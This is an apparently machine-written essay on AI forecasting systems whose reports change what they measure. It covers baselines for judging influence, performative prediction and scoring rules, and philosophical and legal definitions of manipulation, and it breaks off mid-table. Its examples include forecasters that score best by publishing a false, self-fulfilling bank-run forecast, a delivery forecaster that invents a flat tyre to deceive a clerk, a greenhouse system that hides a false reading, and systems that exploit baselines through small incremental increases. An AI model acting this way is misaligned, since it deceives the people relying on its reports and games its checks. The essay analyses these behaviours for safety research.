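Suppose a fishing port has had an AI storm forecaster for ten years, and the quantity being measured is whether the port loses a boat that night. Before the system arrived, skippers watched their barometers, and the chance of losing a boat on a stormy night was 30%. They no longer do. If the system warns of a storm, most of them now stay in harbour, and the chance is 5%. If a storm comes and the system has given no warning, they all sail, and the chance is 60%.

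A storm is coming tonight, and the system withholds its warning. It has only one chance to warn, so saying nothing is the same as doing nothing from now on. A human forecaster would have issued the warning that the system withheld. A randomly chosen report would be a warning one time in ten.

| Baseline | Chance of a loss under the baseline | Effect of withholding the warning | Effect of issuing it |
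|---|---|---|---|
| Silence tonight | 60% | none | −55 points |
| System never built | 30% | +30 points | −25 points |
| Human forecaster | 5% | +55 points | none |
| Random report | 54.5% | +5.5 points | −49.5 points |

If the baseline is silence, issuing the warning has a great deal of influence and withholding it has none, so a ban on influence would forbid the warning. If the baseline is the human forecaster, who would have issued the warning, withholding it has a great deal of influence and issuing it has none, so the same ban would require the warning.

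If the baseline is a port where nobody built the system, neither warning nor staying silent complies with the ban on influence. The system could match that port's 30% chance of a loss only by warning of about 55% of storms, chosen at random, which would restore the danger that skippers faced before they had the system. The random baseline, implicit in Ay and Polani's information flow, makes silence look almost harmless because the system is silent on most nights.

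The human baseline depends on the human's skill. If the human forecaster would have missed the storm, the baseline is no warning, and the system's warning counts as influence because the system forecast the weather better.

### How silence can have an effect

People who expect a warning learn something when none comes. Suppose there is a storm one night in ten, and the system has warned of 95% of storms without ever raising a false alarm. For a skipper who hears nothing, the chance of a storm is

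(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0055,

or about half a percent instead of 10%. The silence works as a forecast of good weather. In the system's first week, before anyone expected warnings, skippers would have learned nothing from it.

Philosophers distinguish doing harm, such as pushing someone into a pond, from allowing it, such as failing to pull them out, and many think that doing harm is harder to justify. Withholding the warning looks like allowing harm, since the storm sinks the boat. But the skippers gave up their barometers because they had the system. Over the whole ten years, the system replaced the barometers and then withheld its warning, which looks more like doing harm. The skippers' reliance counts as part of the system's effect if the baseline is a port without the system, but not if the baseline is the system staying silent.

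Another problem is that too many omissions qualify as causes. If a neighbour promises to water your plants and forgets, the plants die because she didn't water them. But they would also have lived if the postman had watered them, so his omission counts too. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, accept that omissions can be causes and add a default to limit which of them count as harm. On their definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than both some alternative and the default. The default can depend on what people have reason to expect. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one, although the causal structure is the same. By this standard, a system that withholds a storm warning in its first week merely fails to help the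 skippers, but it harms them if it does so after ten years, when they have come to expect warnings.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm against a default action instead of a default outcome. The default might be a placebo when assessing the harm done by a drug, or standard clinical policy when assessing a negligent medical decision. Beckers and colleagues object that, by definition, anyone who takes the default action then cannot do harm, even a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. Measuring influence against a baseline report has the same drawback, because a system that gives that report has no influence by definition, even if the report starts a bank run.

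### Releasing an answer or abstaining

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, chose abstention as their baseline. Their proposal combines a predictor whose training gives it no stake in outcomes with a guardrail that checks each answer before release. The designers first name a harmful event H. The predictor then estimates how likely H is if the system releases the answer, and how likely it is if the system abstains on this one question and treats all others as before. The guardrail compares the two in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

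Δ = logit P(H | do(release)) − logit P(H | do(abstain)).

If Δ reaches a set threshold, the system abstains.

For the bank forecast, H is the bank's failure and Δ is logit(0.70) − logit(0.05), or 3.79. For the hospital alarm, H is the patient's deterioration. If the alarm lowers the chance of H from 80% to 26%, Δ is −2.43 and the guardrail allows the alarm. Unlike influence, seeing to it and actual causation, this comparison separates the two cases, because someone has specified which outcome is bad. The guardrail limits only increases in the chance of that outcome, so it would not stop a report that delayed deliveries unless the designers had listed late deliveries as a harm.

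Log-odds also give more weight to rare events. Raising the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.31 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04.

Bengio and colleagues state that their comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option. They write that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstention carries its own risk. Abstention does carry a risk at the fishing port. Suppose the system is about to issue a false all-clear that would raise the chance of losing a boat to 61%, from 60% if it stayed silent. Because silence is almost as dangerous as the all-clear, Δ is only 0.04, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would release the all-clear. Compared with a port that never had the system, the increase would be 1.29.

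Bengio and colleagues also compare the system's whole deployment with a second baseline, a policy of abstaining on every question. Under that policy the skippers would have kept using their barometers, so this baseline does not assume that they rely on the system. The comparison also includes effects that accumulate across answers. A hundred answers that each add 0.05 to the log-odds of a harm would all stay below a threshold of 0.1, but if the increases simply add up, they raise its chance from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues treat a limit on the total as a separate condition that someone has to check or assume for each deployment.

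### Fixing the baseline by convention

No fact about storms or banks settles which baseline is correct, so one option is to choose a baseline by convention and announce it in advance. The port authority could define each night's baseline as the warning that a published checklist gives for that night's barometer and wind readings. Skippers would know what they could rely on, and an examiner could work out the baseline without having to imagine what the port would be like if nobody had built the system.

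The objection is that a capable system can exploit any convention. If silence is always permitted, the system can get people to depend on its warnings and then stay silent when a disaster would suit it. If the baseline moves with the present state, as it does under stepwise inaction, a system that may move a bank's risk of failure at most one percentage point from the baseline can raise it by half a point a day, or 50 points in a hundred days. If the baseline is a human's forecast, the system can try to influence the human. Even a fixed checklist will sometimes produce a report that happens to suit the system.

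Most of these methods work only if the system can alter the baseline or choose when to use it, and the authority can restrict both. It can fix the checklist before deployment, keep the system away from the instruments, and have someone else work out the baseline.

A rule can also use two baselines at once. For example, it could forbid the system from raising the chance of a loss above either the level under silence or the level without the system. The storm warning complies, because 5% is below both 60% and 30%. Silence and the false all-clear both break the rule, because each leaves the chance of a loss above 30%. A similar rule for the bank would catch the daily half-point increases, as long as the examiner compares the hundredth day with the first. The system could still benefit when the checklist happens to produce a report that suits it, but the result would be no worse than what people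 accepted when they agreed to the checklist.

A fixed baseline goes out of date, however. After ten years, few skippers may still know how to read a barometer, and the figure of 30% for a port without the system becomes a guess. The authority could raise it towards 60% to reflect what would happen if the system vanished tomorrow, but at 60% withholding the warning would no longer break the rule.

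## Reports that change what they report

A rule could avoid the choice of baseline by requiring only that a report still be correct after people have reacted to it. But in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), he thought this was a problem for forecasts of social events in general, but not for forecasts of natural ones.

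The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite effect in 1948. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that becomes true because it changes how people behave. He illustrated it with a run on an imaginary bank and mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025) explain in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that hospitals now see both effects. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission. Doctors may also withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies. Anyone who compared the mortality model's forecasts with the death records would find them accurate.

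### When a correct public forecast exists

Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern mathematically. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied price forecasts. Herbert Simon's paper studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public forecast exists if the quantity being forecast stays within limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

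For a yes-or-no event, a simpler argument is enough. Let f(p) be the true chance of the event after a forecaster publishes the probability p. The difference f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because f(p) is a probability. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p, so f(p) = p and that report is a fixed point.

The hospital alarm has a fixed point, but reporting it is not best for patients. If the share of patients that nurses treat rises evenly from 10% after an alarm of 10% to 90% after an alarm of 80%, the only correct report is about 48%. Nurses would then treat about 53% of these patients, and 48 in every hundred would deteriorate. An incorrect report of 80% would lead nurses to treat 90% of them, and only 26 in every hundred would deteriorate.

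There may also be no fixed point. Suppose nurses treat everyone whose alarm is above 50% and nobody else. Any report above 50% then lowers the true chance to 20%, and any other report leaves it at 80%, so no number is correct.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster would have to know every equation in the model, including how much people will believe the forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a more general model of an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

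In Palacio-Vera's own model, the result depends on how people respond to each other. Drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam do the opposite of what they expect others to do, while depositors in a bank run do what they expect others to do. If everyone behaves like the depositors and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not, because the public forecast creates the expectations that make it true.

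*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that a forecaster can learn to make correct forecasts without knowing f, even if f has jumps. One suitable method keeps a record of past errors. For each new case, it looks for a forecast at which those errors cancel out, giving more weight to errors from similar cases and similar forecasts. After n rounds, the final predictor picks one of the n earlier forecasting rules at random and applies it. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method needs many similar events, so it would help more with hospital patients than with a single bank.

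Perdomo's standard of correctness is calibration, which requires forecasts to match outcomes on average, both overall and within many subgroups. In the hospital where nurses treat everyone above 50%, an alarm could meet this standard by switching at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number. Half the patients would get treatment, and on average half would deteriorate. But who gets treated would depend on the tiny difference between the two reports, which has nothing to do with the patients.

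Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecaster can have the worst possible accuracy. In his example, the true chance of the event is one percentage point above any forecast of 50% or less, and one point below any higher forecast. A calibrated forecaster has to stay close to 50%, which gives an expected squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A forecaster that announces 0% makes the true chance 1% and has an expected squared error of 0.01.

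Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as forecast them. That makes sense when someone has chosen the direction, as when a school wants more pupils to graduate. But squared error doesn't depend on the direction. In his example, announcing 100% has the same error as announcing 0%, whether the event is graduating or dropping out.

### A bank run that scores well

Calibration is a property of forecasts, and a forecaster paid by a proper scoring rule may have a reason to give up that property. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true chance of a run becomes

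f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The system can honestly report any of these.

Now suppose the system maximises its expected quadratic score. If it announces a certain run, then

f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946.

A forecast of 100% scores 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. No other report does as well:

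| Report | True chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The report with the highest expected score, a 100% chance of a bank run, is false. It also makes a run almost certain, though the bank would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10%. Announcing 100% instead of an honest 90% adds 0.078 to the expected score by making the outcome more predictable, while the penalty for misreporting subtracts only 0.006.

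### How far the best report is from the truth

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Write G(p) for an honest forecaster's expected score when the true chance is p, which for the quadratic score is 1 − 2p(1 − p). Under any smooth proper rule, the expected score for reporting p is

G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p).

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of this expression is zero there, which gives

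p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if f′(p) = 0, meaning a small change in the forecast would not affect the true chance, or if G′(p) = 0, meaning p is the point where an honest forecaster's score is lowest (50% for the quadratic score). Either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if f comes from a suitably smooth random family, the probability that a best-scoring report strictly inside the range is a fixed point is zero.

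The problem remains even when there is only one fixed point. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly inside the range, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world where that is the only fixed point but some other report scores better. In that world, the true chance always moves by less than the forecast does.

The equation also limits the error. For the quadratic score, G′/G″ is p − ½, so the error is at most half of f's steepest slope. If adding one point to the forecast never changes the true chance by more than 0.2 points, the best report is within 10 percentage points of the true chance and within 12.5 points of the fixed point. For other rules, the error is at most the steepest slope of f times the largest absolute value of G′, divided by the smallest value of G″.

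Simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that substantial errors are common. With two outcomes and a linear f, the worst simulated error equalled the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. They also generated 1,000 random linear worlds with five outcomes each, of which 948 finished within the time allowed. On average, the best report was a Euclidean distance of 0.100 from the true distribution, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Its average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence and when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability, with the second correlation somewhat stronger.

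### Changing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no questions, the designer can shrink the error by choosing G so that G′/G″ is small. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use such exponential rules to show that a best-scoring report can come arbitrarily close to the truth, as long as the designer knows a bound on the slope of f.

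The drawback is that accuracy matters far more in some parts of the range than in others. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope may be as high as 0.5, K has to be 50. The same small misreport then lowers the score about 4,000 times as much near two thirds as near one half. A model trained on such a score might forecast badly around 50%, where mistakes would barely lower its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has the same drawback.

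With three or more outcomes, even this repair is impossible. Suppose the bank can survive, fail or be taken over. We can picture the possible forecasts as a triangular map, where altitude is an honest forecaster's expected score and each contour line joins forecasts with the same score. In some worlds, moving the report along a contour pushes the true probabilities uphill, so the forecaster loses little by misreporting and gains more from the change in the world. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to construct such a world for any proper scoring rule. As the forecaster's influence shrinks, the error that no rule can prevent shrinks no faster than in proportion to it.

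*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) counts a report as honest if it gives the chance the event would have had without the forecast. In one of the paper's models, the true chance moves part of the way from this original value towards the forecast. Suppose the original chance is 70% and it moves a fifth of the way. Under the Brier score, the forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting 76.7% instead of the honest 70%, which raises the true chance to 71.3%.

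Chan then adds an expected audit penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the report and the original chance. If the penalty equals that square, the best report falls to 72.5%, and a penalty ten times as large lowers it to 70.4%. But no penalty, however large, brings it to exactly the original 70%. Chan proves the same for every strictly proper rule in both of his models of influence, except when the original chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

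Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens and relying on the audit alone. A forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable world and does best by reporting the original chance. The hospital alarm would report 80%, the number the nurses need. However, the auditor has to detect how far a report is from the original chance, and that chance is what the forecaster was supposed to estimate. Chan also notes that it is unclear how anyone would penalize an algorithm for failing an audit.

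### Optimising accuracy while holding the effect fixed

A thought experiment by Benya Fallenstein suggests changing how the system chooses its report instead of how people score it. A predictor has to call each of a tennis player's next ten matches a win or a loss before the first begins. The player normally has a 75% chance of winning each match. After two matches, however, the player reads the predictions and, if all ten are losses, loses the remaining eight.

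Predicting ten wins is honest and gets an average of 7.5 predictions right. Predicting ten losses gets an average of 0.25 right in each of the first two matches and is always right in the last eight, for an average total of 8.5. A predictor that maximises its number of correct predictions will therefore predict ten losses.

The predictions enter this calculation in two ways. They affect how the player plays, and the predictor compares them with the results. Fallenstein proposes optimising only the comparison. The predictor may give a set of predictions only if, with that set's effect on the player held fixed, no other set would have matched the results better.

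Predicting ten losses fails the test. A player who has read that prediction has a 75% chance of winning each of the first two matches and will lose the last eight, so the most accurate prediction would be two wins followed by eight losses, which gets 9.5 calls right on average. After reading any other set of predictions, the player still has a 75% chance of winning every match, so the most accurate prediction is ten wins, and that is the only set that passes. In some other cases, no single set passes and the predictor has to choose at random between several.

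Research on performative prediction makes the same distinction. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for reporting p when the true chance is q.

- A report p is performatively optimal if it maximises S(p, f(p)), so that the world changes with the report.
- A report p* is performatively stable if it maximises S(p, f(p*)) over all p, so that the world stays as p* made it.

The terms "stable" and "optimal" come from a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. In the bank example, these are 10%, 60% and 90%. The optimal report of 100% is not stable, because it leads to a true chance of 94.6%, for which a report of 94.6% would have scored better.

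Stability is also easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that you can tell whether a model is stable from the data that arise when people use it. To show that a model is optimal, you have to know what would have happened under every alternative.

Some common training methods lead to stable reports. A developer can repeatedly retrain a forecaster on the outcomes that followed its last forecast, so that each new forecast matches those outcomes. Gradient training can have a similar result if each step moves the forecast towards the latest outcomes without accounting for the forecast's effect on later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that both methods reach a fixed point under suitable conditions. They also find that prediction markets come close to one when each trader has little weight.

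### Choosing between honest reports

A rule requiring every report to be a fixed point would work poorly in most of the five cases. The original bank forecast would comply, and so would a delivery forecaster that predicts lateness and then ensures it. The hospital alarm would break the rule. The rule would forbid the greenhouse system's and the evaluator's reports only because they are wrong, and it would not cover the lamp or the effect on the next model.

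A more basic objection is that choosing among several fixed points is itself a form of influence. In the newspaper example, predictions of 10% and 90% are both honest and have the same expected score, but choosing one over the other changes the chance of a run by 80 percentage points. In an extreme case, someone always takes whichever of two boxes the predictor names, so either prediction would be correct and honesty gives no reason to prefer one. Fallenstein also left open the possibility that in many realistic situations every fixed point involves manipulation.

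The scoring rule can determine which fixed point the forecaster reports, even if no one intended it to. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point between others never scores best, which rules out 60% for the bank. The quadratic score scores 10% and 90% equally, but the exponential rule with G′(p) = e^(Kp) gives honest forecasters a higher score when the event is likelier, so it favours 90%. A designer who adopted it to make the forecaster honest would also reward the forecaster for a bank run. The rule's mirror image favours 10%, so the designer still has to decide which outcome to reward.

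Oesterheld and colleagues, citing Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, write that an AI predictor should ideally not consider how to influence the world at all. Failing that, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. People could also limit a predictor to questions with a single, desirable fixed point. There is only one fixed point if the slope of f always stays below one, but checking this requires some knowledge of how people will react. A single fixed point can also be bad, like the 48% report in the hospital. Other proposals make predictors compete or change the question, for example by asking for a forecast under each possible response.

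Repeated retraining does not select a fixed point for its score. Where it ends up depends on where it starts, and Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than a system that searches for the most rewarding outcome. It removes one reason for the system to prefer a bank run. But if the newspaper's first forecast is 59%, retraining gradually lowers it to 10%, while a first forecast of 61% rises to 90%. An unintended run would harm depositors as much as an intended one, and anyone who understood the process could choose the outcome by choosing the first forecast.

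It is also unclear whether a predictor would look for fixed points by itself. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* raised this question about a general-purpose prediction machine. John_Maxwell (2019) argued in response, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, that such a machine might represent itself as just another object in the world. It would then have no special reason to look for self-fulfilling predictions, and could not know its own answer while still working it out.

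One objection is that training can favour such predictions anyway. If developers train the machine on outcomes that its answers affect, models that happen to take account of the effect will be right more often. This objection is weaker if developers train the machine only on past data and then stop updating it. Another objection is that the machine may need only a rough model of itself to make such predictions. If it has learned that "the box on the desk" tends to make gloomy prophecies that come true, it may give a gloomy answer because it expects the box to give one, and the answer may then come true.

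Ordinary use can have the same result. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who ask a machine the same question repeatedly. Each new answer takes account of how people will react to the last one, until the answer stops changing. Demski gave a similar example, in which a person and a machine settle into a fixed point without either having to look for one. The person often does what the machine predicts, so their behaviour becomes a little more regular. The machine learns the pattern, and its next predictions make the behaviour more regular still.

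## Manipulation as philosophers and lawyers define it

Many measured quantities are human choices, such as how people vote, whether depositors withdraw their savings and what customers buy, and people can come to do what a machine predicts. Changing people's choices in the wrong way is ordinarily called manipulation, so a simple rule for a measuring system might be "do not manipulate anyone". This rule should permit an honest warning and forbid a lie, which is roughly what a hospital wants from an alarm.

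The rule can only be as exact as its definition of manipulation, and philosophers disagree about how to define it. Most place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

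### Bypassing reason

On the first account, a manipulator changes what people do without engaging their capacity to deliberate. The clearest example is an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes viewers want a drink by flashing a message too quickly for them to notice. Real subliminal advertising is probably much weaker than its reputation. This account doesn't fit most everyday manipulation, in which people still deliberate. If a woman makes her brother feel guilty about skipping a family dinner, he still thinks about whether to go, and the guilt is one of the things he weighs.

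Widening the account to cover every influence that isn't a reason would make it too broad. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking can put people off cigarettes without telling them anything new, but few people would call the pictures manipulative. The same is true of dressing smartly for a job interview. A hospital alarm that flashes red would also count as manipulation, because the colour isn't evidence about the patient.

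Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a narrower version, in which manipulation is hidden influence. It affects people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and could not easily become aware of. The definition covers a surgeon who quietly steers patients towards an operation by quoting a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. It does not cover nagging or peer pressure, which are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that a manipulator hides the intention rather than the influence, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither. AI researchers often use the hidden-influence definition anyway. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that the system conceals.

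### Trickery

Noggle proposed a well-known version of the second account in 1996. In his account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and a jealousy that nothing justifies. The standard counterexamples are again nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. A friend who threatens to sulk may mean it, and then the person who gives in has believed nothing false.

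Self-fulfilling forecasts cause a different problem for this account. In the newspaper example, forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run would each have been correct once readers had reacted. If the system publishes 90%, its readers come to believe something true, their fear is proportionate to the danger, and those who withdraw their money have a good reason to do so. Nothing in their beliefs, emotions or reasoning is faulty, even though the system chose which forecast to publish and so which reasons they would have.

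The hospital alarm has the opposite problem. Its 80% is the risk without treatment, so a nurse who reads it as a forecast of what will actually happen has a false belief. Whether the alarm involves trickery therefore depends on whether the hospital has explained what the number means.

Defenders of the account also disagree about whose standard decides that a belief or emotion is faulty. Some use the manipulator's own standard, so a person who passes on a false rumour they believe is not manipulating anyone. Others use an objective standard. For an AI system, the first standard requires an examiner to find out what the system represents as true, and the second could classify an honest forecasting error as manipulation.

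### Pressure and carelessness

The third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

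A measuring system could easily use pressure of this kind. Suppose an exercise app forecasts that a user will go running tomorrow and then sends him reminders every ten minutes until he does. The app has told him nothing false and hidden nothing, so neither the trickery account nor the hidden-influence view applies. But it has made its forecast come true by wearing him down. Iago, however, manipulates Othello without pressure, so most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate people.

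Joel Rudinow combined the accounts in 1978 when he defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers more of the examples but doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle suggested in 2025 that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes, and that the mistake under pressure is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. It isn't clear that pressure always works this way, since the patient who wants to please the doctor might be judging sensibly. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and that cases range gradually from clear manipulation to ordinary influence.

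Michael Klenk focuses on the manipulator's attitude instead. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he calls the trickery account the most influential one but rejects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his own view as holding that manipulators are careless about whether their method of influence reveals any reason to do what they want. They need not intend to deceive anyone.

Klenk's definition fits AI systems better than one modelled on Iago. A forecaster that searches for the report with the highest expected score would publish a forecast of a bank run if that report had the highest expected score, whether or not it helped readers decide well. A proper scoring rule rewards accuracy, but the search takes no account of what readers have reason to do. A conscientious bank analyst could publish the same forecast. On Klenk's view the forecaster would be manipulating people and the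 analyst would not, so an examiner who read only the forecasts could not tell which was manipulative.

### Four features of manipulation by AI

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how to define manipulation so that the definition covers software whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone. They identify four features such a definition might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They discuss how to measure each but do not settle on one definition.

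An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward, or reduces its loss, during training. For example, a system that recommends videos may gain by making its users more predictable, because it can then hold their attention more easily. This example is close to the problem of measurement. But systems don't always act on their incentives, and they can manipulate people without having an incentive to. An untrained system could do so by chance, although this would be extremely unlikely.

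A system that tries actions at random during training might do something covert and harmful once and never repeat it. Requiring intent is meant to separate such accidents from a systematic pattern. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what it does. They found no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition that leaves it out loses this distinction.

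Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. When people are aware of the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they do not. Asking people whether they noticed the influence is an unreliable test, because the question can prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what people must be unaware of for influence to count as covert. A user may know that an app makes recommendations without knowing how its developer trained it, and even the developer may not understand how the app chooses what to recommend.

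Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so the problem of the baseline returns. The baseline for a social media recommendation system might be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Someone also has to decide which changes are bad, and that is hard to do neutrally if the feed has shifted people's political views. Some researchers avoid this judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system which chooses the order of a pupil's mathematics exercises is supposed to change what the pupil believes.

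For a measuring system, harm is perhaps the least helpful of the four features. Suppose a canteen uses an AI system both to forecast how many people will order soup and to greet diners at the door. The system forecasts a busy day for soup, then recommends the soup to diners, truthfully and openly. The soup is good and nobody is worse off. But the manager wanted to know what people like to eat, and the figure now partly measures how well the system sells soup.

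### The European prohibition

The European Union has made one definition into law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, bans companies from selling, deploying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

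- It deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- It does so with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of one or more people.
- The distortion works by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- As a result, they decide something that they would otherwise have decided differently.
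- The decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition covers effects as well as objectives, so the system's provider need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour. The techniques must still be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative", and the Act does not define the last term. According to the Act's recital on manipulation, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors external to the system.

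The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it understands the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines focus on covert techniques that bypass people's rational defences, but also include techniques that people notice but cannot resist. "Purposefully manipulative" thus covers most of what the bypassing and hidden-influence accounts cover, and some of what the pressure account covers. The law firm Wiggin says the guidelines' examples of systems that the Act could prohibit include chatbots that impersonate other people. The guidelines do not bind courts, and regulators have to assess each case separately.

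*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed interpreting "purposefully" in terms of incentive, intent and covertness. It defined intent as a systematic pattern of behaviour rather than human-like reasoning. This would let a regulator act against a system that had learned on its own to manipulate people. The regulator would also have to measure all three features, but Carroll and colleagues found no reliable way to do so.

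The Act's conditions suit a law that punishes serious abuses, but they are much too narrow for a rule about measurement. The system in the canteen meets none of the first three conditions. A pollster's chatbot that shifted voting intentions by two points would spoil the poll, but it might not cause anyone significant harm.

### Verdicts on the five cases

A ban on manipulation would rule out only some of the ways the delivery forecaster can make a parcel late. If the booking system accepts the postponement automatically, the forecaster has manipulated nobody, because vans and booking systems don't deliberate. If a clerk has to approve the change and the forecaster invents a flat tyre, it has manipulated the clerk by deception. If it simply asks for a later van and the clerk agrees, it hasn't manipulated the clerk. In all three cases the parcel is equally late and the forecast scores equally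 well.

The greenhouse system breaks the rule only through what it tells people. Its false report misleads the owner, and the lamp keeps anyone who checks the thermometer from noticing. On the trickery account this is manipulation, at least if the system knows the true temperature. The ban here covers a wrong that barely affects the measured quantity. It would also cover a weather app that flattered its users into renewing their subscriptions, even though the flattery has no effect on the rain.

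None of the three main accounts of manipulation clearly covers the bank forecast. The forecaster publishes its figure openly, the figure is right, and depositors who read it have a sound reason to withdraw. The Act would not cover it either, because although a bank failure is a significant harm, an accurate public forecast hardly impairs anyone's ability to make an informed decision. A ban on manipulation therefore permits the forecast, and it permits the hospital alarm for much the same reasons.

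Whether the evaluator manipulates anyone depends on who is affected. The next model, which learns from the grades, is not a person whose decision could be impaired. The developer does form a false belief about which answers are better, but a biased evaluator isn't necessarily trying to cause it. Klenk's account might apply if the evaluator were indifferent to whether its grades reflected quality. Even then, the complaint would be about the developer's decision, although the grades had changed the next model.

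### Hidden and open persuasion

The best direct evidence suggests that hidden influence is not much stronger than open influence, so we can't assume that a ban on the hidden kind would remove most of the danger despite these gaps. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

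| Treatment | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
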